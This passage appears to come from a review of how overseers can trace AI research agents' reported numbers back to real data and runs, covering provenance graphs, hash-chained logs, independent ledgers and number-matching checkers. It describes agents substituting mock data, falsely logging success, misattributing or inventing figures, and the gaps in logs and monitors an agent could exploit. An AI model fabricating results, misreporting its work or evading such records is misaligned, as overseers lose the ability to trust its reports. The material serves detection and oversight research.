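where K(e) is the set of names that identify the result, such as a file name or web address, and refs(c) is the set of names in the call's arguments. If one call saves trial.csv and a later call asks for the mean of a column in trial.csv, the two share a name. An overseer could follow that link from the analysis to the script that made up the data. But an agent often just runs "python analysis.py", and then the name of the data file appears only inside the script.

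For such cases, AgentTrails looks for weaker evidence, such as a value or column name that occurs in both places. It stores these links as candidates, and a language model can then propose changes to the graph. The system rejects any change that would make a result depend on a later step. It keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes separate, so an overseer can decide which to rely on. Wu and colleagues demonstrated a prototype on a physics problem and an analysis of gene data. They have marked 234 correct links in 10 logs by hand, but haven't yet reported how many of these the system finds.

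### Linking claims to evidence

A complete graph of a run can still leave out the claims made in the report. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that PROV and tools such as DVC record what a system ran, but not which evidence supports which claim. They propose scoring research agents on how many of their claims are linked to evidence and whether those links are sound.

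*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a format for recording where data came from. Each claim gets its own entry, with an identifier and a link to the file and field that the value came from. A separate entry records who or what checked the claim and the verdict. In the paper's invented example, a draft gives a score as 87.4 but the linked table contains 84.7, so the checker marks the claim as failed. If a later draft corrects the number, the old claim and its verdict stay in the log.

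For the blood-pressure trial, the claim about 4.2 mmHg would point to a line in a saved output file, and that line would point to a version of the script and the hash of trial.csv. An overseer could then search for all claims without evidence instead of reading the whole log. This is still a proposal. Yin and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with such a record, but they haven't done so. They also say that the format doesn't prevent fabrication.

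Some working systems implement parts of this idea. The system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) stores files, events and approval decisions for each run. *Paper Pilot* (2026) is meant to link every reported number to the code version, data hash, seed, software environment and logs behind it, although its format for these links is still basic. *ScientistOne* (2026) requires every numerical claim to be traceable to a recorded output, such as an execution log.

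The last requirement would catch a number that exists only in the text, but not the fallback branch's invented 4.2, which is also in the execution log. To show where the data came from, the chain from claim to output has to continue back to the input data.

### Who writes the record

A provenance record can itself be wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, distinguish four ways in which a link can enter a record:

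| Origin | How the link arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The software that runs the agent records it as it happens | The Python process read trial.csv |
| Inferred | A person or model works it out afterwards | The result changed when the overseer shuffled the labels, so it depends on the data |
| Declared | The agent states it | "Source: trial.csv" in the report |
| Derived | A program computes it from other links | The report cites the output, and the run that produced the output read trial.csv, so the file may have contributed to the report |

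Declared links are the weakest. An agent that has substituted mock data may still write "Source: trial.csv" because it took the filename from the task description. Magentic, the agent system that saved a web page in place of a missing file, logged "Successfully fetched data". An instrumented record is stronger because the agent doesn't choose its content. The operating system records a failed attempt to open a file whether or not the agent mentions it.

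An instrumented link still covers only what the software can observe. Wang and colleagues point out that no one can tell from a log whether one thing depended on another. Testing for dependence requires an experiment, such as the reruns with changed inputs, and the result is an inferred link. To trust the 4.2, an overseer therefore needs an instrumented record for the first question and either a rerun or a record of each operation for the second.

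The survey treats protection against later changes as a separate property. A plain log is a file its owner can edit. A tamper-evident log reveals edits, and an attested log comes with a statement, usually a digital signature, that an outsider can check. The agent provenance systems in the survey didn't establish either form of protection.

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain, an idea that *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps. Each entry eᵢ receives a hash that also covers the previous one:

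hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing the third entry changes h₃ and every hash after it. But whoever keeps the log can edit the entry and recompute the rest of the chain, which will then look intact. Such an edit can be detected if someone else, such as a public timestamping service, already has a copy of the latest hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain, makes the same point about logs in general. If the organisation that runs the agent also runs the log, an outsider still has to trust that organisation.

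A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If the agent ran the script with the mock data outside the recorder, the chain would still be valid, but the script would be missing from it.

The remedy is a second record from a different source. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email would look approved from the agent's log alone, because the log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. The mail gateway confirms that the email left the firm, but the server that issues permissions has no approval on file.

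The rule Zhao and colleagues propose for deciding such claims also applies to data. Suppose an agent's operator says that every number in a report comes from authentic trial data. A single number shown to come from mock data disproves the claim, even if half the records are lost. To confirm the claim, the overseer needs evidence that the records cover every number. If they don't, the claim remains undecided.

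*Hearsay* (2026) automates the comparison between two records. It treats the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and writes the usual log, as untrusted. A separate process therefore stores every request to the model and every reply in a ledger that the harness can't change. One check finds omissions, which are items in the ledger that the harness's log lacks. The reverse check finds fabricated or rewritten entries, which appear in the log but not in the ledger. The comparison follows fixed rules because readers who were only given the ledger didn't give better answers. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words, and the ledger proves only that the model produced those words. If a model falsely writes that it has loaded the trial data, that statement will still appear in the ledger.

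Separate records also have to be out of the agent's reach. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent never gains control of the kernel. Many people run agents on their own computers with full administrator rights, where an agent could in principle switch off the monitor or edit its output.

### Where the chain ends

Even a complete, unaltered record that leads from the 4.2 in the report to a file with a known hash doesn't show that anybody measured a patient's blood pressure. The hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, and a file of random numbers has an equally valid hash. A PROV record doesn't guarantee real data either, because PROV allows entities to be "real or imaginary".

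Recording every operation doesn't help here either. Abramyan and colleagues tested CompProv on several calculations, including the calibration of a gauge block, a precisely made piece used as a standard of length. Seven of the thirteen inputs were missing from the published record, so they reconstructed the calculation with documented assumptions. CompProv then replayed it exactly. An exact replay confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the assumed inputs were right.

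The first link therefore has to come from someone who knows how the data arose, such as the data custodian (the person or institution responsible for keeping the data). In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a protocol that a custodian could use. He argues that the party whose activity an agent's log describes currently also produces the log. In his protocol, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for what it observed and publishes the receipt in encrypted form. If the service were the trial's data server, the receipt could include the hash of the file it sent. An agent that never downloaded the file would have no receipt, and if an agent later replaced the file, the hash on its receipt would not match the replacement. Figuera specified the protocol and measured the speed of its cryptographic steps, but did not test its use with research data.

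When a custodian signs the data, readers have to trust the custodian instead of the agent. In the European stroke trial, the neurologist who invented patients was responsible for the centre's data. Signed files from that centre would have passed every check described here, including the hash comparison. The blood samples exposed the fraud because they were physical evidence independent of the table.

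A measuring instrument can supply the first link if it signs each reading as it takes it. A blood-pressure monitor with its own signing key would make it much harder for an agent or a doctor to type in 120 invented readings, though it would not establish whose blood pressure was measured. How far back an overseer needs to trace the data depends on who might have invented it. A hash from the custodian is enough to rule out invention by the AI agent, but an overseer who suspects the custodian needs the instrument's own records or a visit to the clinic.

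### Release rates, cost and privacy

Outsiders usually cannot follow even the first steps of this chain, because most developers do not release seeds or execution traces. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of research systems came with code and 71% with prompts, but only 38% came with seeds or traces. Of the 19 systems for AI and machine learning research, 8 (42%) came with seeds or traces.

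The 38% overstates how many runs an outsider could check, because either a seed or a trace was enough to count. ResearchAgent, for example, released seeds but no traces. A seed lets an overseer repeat a program's random steps but doesn't show where the program's data came from. Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the released code still runs. The labels seem fairly reliable. A second person who labelled ten of the systems agreed on 90% of the released materials, although they read only the abstracts.

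Added computing time explains little of this gap, at least for simple records. Hashing a file the size of trial.csv takes a fraction of a second. Agent-Warden slowed its test programs by 0.2% to 3.5%, and AgentLoupe's average slowdown was below 8%. SPADE slowed programs by 13.4% while losing most of the events. Recording every operation slows programs far more. CompProv made its test calculations roughly two to ten times slower. That wouldn't matter for the blood-pressure script but would be prohibitive for a program that trains a model for a week. Yin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which most files get only an identifier and a hash, and the system saves detailed evidence for selected claims.

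Legal requirements may make logs more common. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require AI systems for certain high-risk uses to be able to record events automatically. As Zhao and colleagues note, the relevant article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so an overseer of a compliant system could still be unable to tell where a number came from.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle to publishing traces. Wang and colleagues note that a trace may contain confidential documents, passwords and users' personal data, and a log of the blood-pressure analysis could include patients' readings in every error message. Removing such data can also remove what an overseer needs to check. Yin and colleagues therefore want redaction to delete the content of an entry but keep the entry itself, so that a reviewer can tell private evidence from missing evidence.

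Hashes help here because the data manager can publish the hash of trial.csv without publishing the file. But a hash protects only data that nobody can guess. If a log contains a separate hash for each patient's reading, and the readings are rounded to whole numbers, each reading has perhaps a hundred plausible values, and anyone can hash them all to find the match. The data manager can prevent this by appending a long random number to each reading before hashing it and giving that number only to the overseer.

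## Matching reported numbers to the runs that produced them

Even when trial.csv is authentic and the script's output depends on it, the report may give a different number from the one the script printed, such as 4.2 mmHg instead of 3.1. This is easy to spot when there is only one script with one output. But an agent that has run hundreds of experiments leaves thousands of numbers in its files, and the overseer has to work out which of them a sentence in the report refers to.

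### Why finding the number in the files proves little

Searching the agent's result files for a reported number can miss most unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this on some of the 135 agent-written papers discussed earlier, the search found matches for between 87% and 95% of the numbers that human checkers had judged unsupported. When they shifted reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, 88% of the shifted numbers still matched a value in the files.

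Coincidence explains much of this. Suppose the files contain 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a made-up number with three decimals matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

With four decimals, the chance falls to about 18%, but agents often save far more than 2,000 values.

Some research systems use value matching to check the papers they write. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one that blanks out any table entry that isn't within 1% of a value in a list of measured results. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) compares each number only with results from the same experimental condition, so a wrong number is less likely to match by chance. It rejects the whole paper if a number in the results section has no match.

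A search can also raise false alarms. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had two AI models check 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. The models agreed that 13 were wrong and 193 were correct. A lookup of stored values caught 1 of the 13 errors. It also flagged 22 of the correct numbers, because the agents had often computed new values from the raw data and no file contained those values yet.

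### What human checkers found in 18 papers

To find out where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result and found 53 unsupported. For 47 of these, the value appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. The remaining 6 had no source in the files.

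| What the paper reported | Where the value appears in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline it was supposed to beat |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | A log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

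The sample doesn't show how common unsupported numbers are, because the researchers deliberately included many that their software had already linked to a source. After they corrected for this, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. The labels seem fairly reliable, because two members of the team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them.

The split of 47 matches to 6 non-matches is weaker evidence of misattribution than it looks, because most invented numbers would also match something in the files. If 88% of wrong numbers match something by chance, 53 invented numbers would produce about 47 matches, the same as in the sample. The case for misattribution therefore depends on the individual matches. The baseline's score looks like a real mix-up, but the 1.57 seconds could easily be a coincidence, in which case the origin of the overhead factor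 is unknown.

### Why a missing number isn't proof of fabrication

A number that is absent from the files may still be genuine. Some of the six came from earlier publications, and the agent had apparently calculated others while writing, without saving them. The researchers found no possible source for the rest, but the agent may also have computed these without saving them.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, describe a false alarm of this kind. Their software flags decimals that don't appear in an agent's logs. It flagged a report that gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.9965 to 0.9985 for a model's accuracy, and the researchers initially classed the report as defective, in a folder with "FabricatedCI" in its name. But the log recorded 25 errors in 10,000 cases, which is an accuracy of 0.9975, and the standard formula gives

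0.9975 ± 1.96 × √(0.9975 × 0.0025 / 10,000) ≈ 0.9975 ± 0.0010.

This is the interval in the report, which also explained how the agent had calculated it. The researchers reclassified the report as clean. In another false alarm, the software flagged a report that described a result as "1.4598 percentage points below" another, because the log contained −1.4598.

### How the checker links a number to a result

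Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It uses no language model and works in five steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The program collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. For each number v, it records the number of decimal places d and the set C of meaningful words nearby. In running text these come from the surrounding 160 characters, and in a table from the row label, column header and caption.
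2. **Index the result files.** For each number u in the agent's data files and logs, the program collects the set E of words in its label or line and in the file path. It leaves out the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number the agent typed there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It also ignores matches in bulk data, such as very long lists.
3. **Match the values.** A result matches if it rounds to the reported number, so |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For percentages, the program also tries 100u, so that 0.0804 can match 8.04%.
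4. **Score the shared words.** For each match, the program calculates

   s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

   where |C ∩ E| is the number of words that the two sets share and |C ∪ E| the number of different words in both together. The highest score among the matches is S.
5. **Compare with decoys.** The program repeats the matching and scoring for ten wrong values, which differ from v by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place in either direction. It then calculates

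   p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / 11.

The program certifies a reported number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. If none of the ten decoys reaches S, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single decoy that ties with the reported number raises p to 0.18, so the reported number has to score higher than all ten.

In one paper, an agent reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two values in its files round to 0.8749. The better match, 0.87487, is labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scores 0.38. None of the decoys, which run from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high, so the program certifies the reported number. A human also labeled it "traceable".

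Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. This value appears 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would accept it. The best match is a configuration setting, but its score of 0.11 is just below the threshold, so the program doesn't certify the number. The human checkers agreed that the value came from the wrong source.

The blood-pressure trial shows how a misattributed number can still pass. Suppose the results file contains:

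```json
{"trial": {"blood_pressure_difference": 3.1},
 "women": {"blood_pressure_difference": 4.2}}
```

The report contains the sentence "The mean difference in blood pressure was 4.2 mmHg." This sentence has five meaningful words (mean, difference, blood, pressure, mmHg), and the label for women has four, three of which also appear in the sentence. Ignoring the file name, the score is 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55, far above the threshold. The decoys run from 3.2 to 5.2 and match no entry, so the program certifies the women's result as the result of the whole trial. The correct entry is not a candidate because its value, 3.1, doesn't match the reported one. If the overall result had been 3.2, one of the decoys would have matched it and tied at 0.55, and the program would not have certified the 4.2.

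### What the checker catches and misses

The researchers fixed the two thresholds before they labelled any numbers. The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers in the labelled sample, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. Given the sample size, the true rate could be between about 84% and 97%. In eight papers reserved for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The program certified only 34% of traceable numbers in the final test and 39% in an earlier one. In the labelled sample, 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers were traceable, so an overseer who treated all uncertified numbers as false would usually be wrong. Some of these traceable numbers fell just below the threshold because their sentences reported several results at once, which added words unrelated to the number being checked. Others came from large tables of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well.

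The word score and the decoys guard against different errors. Among numbers with a matching value outside bulk data, 77% were traceable, and requiring a high enough word score raised this to 92%. Adding the decoys didn't improve that figure, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the program would have certified from 19% to 1.3%. The decoys therefore matter most if an agent invents numbers, which may be rare in this sample.

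The researchers also ran the program on 99 of the 135 papers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to differences in how many of the agents' numbers were traceable, because the program recognised about half of the traceable numbers for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents combined. Writing style may also contribute, since sentences crowded with numbers are harder to match. The four GPT-6 Astra papers contained about 28 checkable numbers each, compared with about 236 for Claude Opus 5.

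The benchmark's judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 a high integrity score, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked the headline results and missed problems elsewhere. The researchers consider this explanation a hypothesis because they read only 14 of the agent's uncertified numbers by hand.

### A language model as the verifier

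A language model can recognise when two descriptions mean the same thing in different words, but counting shared words can't. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, about twice as many as the program did in the same sample. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted 7. All 19 appeared in the files but belonged to something else.

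The model's approval was as reliable as the program's. On the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used to adjust any method, 89% of those each method accepted were traceable. The model made more mistakes because it accepted far more numbers. When both methods accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases.

An overseer could therefore rely most on numbers that both methods accept and have a person check the rest, starting with those that both reject. But the methods aren't fully independent, because the program selected the matches that the model saw.

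### Recording the source while writing

When the agent writes a sentence containing a number, it can usually record where the number came from. An early system, described in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024), links each number in a paper to the lines of code that produced it. The writing agent in *ScientistOne* records the log line for each number, and 627 of 639 numbers were within 5% of a value on their line. But with that tolerance, a reported 4.2 would pass when the logged value is 4.4. The check also doesn't show whether the agent picked the right line for the sentence.

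Nguyen and Bagci's system, PaperAnchor, goes further and recomputes each number. For every number it writes, the agent supplies a few lines of Python that calculate the value from the raw data. A program runs this code after each edit and reports any difference. On the 300 numbers mentioned above, this caught 12 of the 13 agreed errors but also flagged 24 of the 193 correct numbers.

The check worked much better when it ran automatically. The researchers planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise them. About 3.1 errors per paper remained without a check, and about 3.0 remained when Claude could choose whether to run it. When the check ran after every edit, no errors remained, even if the prompt told Claude not to weaken the paper's main results.

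PaperAnchor can still miss a misattributed number if the agent's code makes the same mistake as the sentence. In one paper, an agent wrote that there were 14 data series, and its code also counted 14. Two were variants of others, so the correct number was 12. In the blood-pressure trial, code that averages only the women's readings would confirm the 4.2.

### Right number, wrong account

Misattribution also occurs when agents only read existing documents. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 540 questions about 2,163 documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The questions cover company accounts, executives' deferred pay and the shareholdings that large investment managers report every quarter.

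One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is the holding listed in the filings for a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

NumTrace records five things for each number in an agent's answer:

- **The source:** the exact place in the filing where the number appears.
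- **The stated meaning:** the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the agent gives it. Scope distinguishes, for example, a single firm from a group.
- **The actual meaning:** the same five properties for the number in the filing.
- **The derivation:** whether the agent copied the number or calculated it, and from which inputs.
- **The first visible error:** the earliest step in the agent's log that disagrees with the correct answer.

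A scoring program then makes three separate checks. The value check tests whether the agent copied the digits and did the arithmetic correctly. The binding check compares the number's stated meaning with its actual meaning. The support check tests whether the cited document is current and supports both the number and its meaning. The 256 shares pass the value check and fail the other two.

Zhu and colleagues call a number that passes the value check but fails the binding check "right number, wrong account". For N scored numbers, the rate of such errors is

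(1/N) Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ),

where Vᵢ is 1 if number i passes the value check and Bᵢ is 1 if it passes the binding check. The separate pass rates aren't enough to calculate this. If an agent passes each check 90% of the time, the rate is zero when the same numbers fail both checks and 10% when different numbers fail each.

| Agent | Numbers scored | Value check passed | Binding check passed | Right number, wrong account | Same error in questions about groups |
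|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 57% |

The agents rarely miscopied a number. Among the numbers that failed at least one check, between 68% and 82% were correct but wrongly described. This share is high partly because it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, it is between 54% and 72%.

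Questions about groups of investment managers were the hardest. In half of the wrong-account errors on these questions, the agent gave one firm's holding as the group's total. Some agents may never have seen the other firms' filings, because they could make at most six searches, each returning five passages, and had no other tools. Only nine groups were suitable for such questions, so the percentages in the last column are uncertain.

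Some misattributed numbers happen to equal the right answer. One question was about a limit in Apple's deferred-pay plan in fiscal 2022. The agent copied the 50% limit from the 2024 document, and the limit was the same in both years. This number would pass a comparison with the correct answer, but it fails the binding check because the evidence is for the wrong year. Across the three agents, 37 of the wrong-account numbers equaled the reference value.

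The researchers fixed 18 kinds of mistake in the scoring program, which raised Claude's pass rate on the binding check from 70.8% to 93.8% with no change in its answers. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 of the scored numbers. Extrapolated to all the scored numbers, the analyst's judgments give an overall pass rate of 88.0% on the binding check, close to the program's 90.6%. But on the group questions, the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled numbers that the program had passed, so the agents may have done even worse there than the table shows.

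### Research papers compared with company filings

In both studies, most of the faulty numbers existed somewhere in the sources, so a simple search would have accepted them. The studies' error rates aren't comparable, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues chose their sample partly by the checker's verdicts and NumTrace leaves out numbers it can't score.

The main difference from company filings is that a research agent writes both the paper and the result files, and it chooses the labels in those files. If it saves a result as "value2", the checker has few words to compare. In company filings, official rules determine what each number means, and the agent can't change those rules.

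NumTrace also has an answer key, which the researchers built from the filings, so its scoring program can detect that 256 belongs to one firm and supply the correct total. New research has no such key, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker has to work without one. It would probably have trouble with the Point72 answer, since a row for one firm's Take-Two shares contains many of the same words as a question about the group's shares. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) proposes checking the value, unit and scale of financial figures, but that wouldn't help either, because "256 shares" is correct on all three.

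Well-labelled result files would make research papers more like filings, because a program could check the reported numbers. If the blood-pressure script saves the difference with the number of patients, the subgroup and the name of the input file, a program can compare each of these with the sentence that reports the difference. Yin and colleagues propose claim-aware records that would link claims to results in this way.

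### Certified numbers from invented data

A correct match between a report and a result file doesn't show that the result came from real data. Suppose the agent's script reads the mock trial.csv, calculates a difference of 4.2 and saves it as "blood_pressure_difference", and the report gives the same number. The checker finds one match with a score of 3/√(5 × 5) = 0.6, no decoy comes close, and it certifies the 4.2. It would do the same for a genuine trial. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that their program certifies where a number came from, and that the experiment behind it may still be flawed.

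Checking only that reported numbers match the runs could miss most of the problems found in *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues. They had a coding agent compare 6,978 results in 144 AI-written papers with the accompanying code. It classed 1,479 of them (21%) as fabricated, a term the researchers use for any mismatch between paper and code, including honest mistakes. The reported number itself was the problem in only 206 cases, usually because it contradicted a saved log. In 99 cases the data weren't those described in the paper, often because the AI that wrote the paper had used mock data. In the other 1,174, the experiment differed from its description, most often because the code used hardcoded or simulated values.

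Matching numbers to runs addresses the 206 cases, or 14% of the total. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted a result with several problems only under the earliest problem. In one of the other cases, a paper reported a success rate of 85.5%. The code had set a base rate of 0.85 and added random noise, so a saved copy of the output would have matched the paper.

To guard against invented inputs, PaperAnchor forbids the agent's code from containing the reported number as a constant and lets it read only data files that existed before the writing session and haven't changed since. It would therefore reject a mock trial.csv that the agent creates while writing the report. But if the agent created the file a day earlier, during the analysis, PaperAnchor would treat it as raw data and confirm the 4.2. The overseer would still have to compare the file with the data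 manager's original to discover the substitution.
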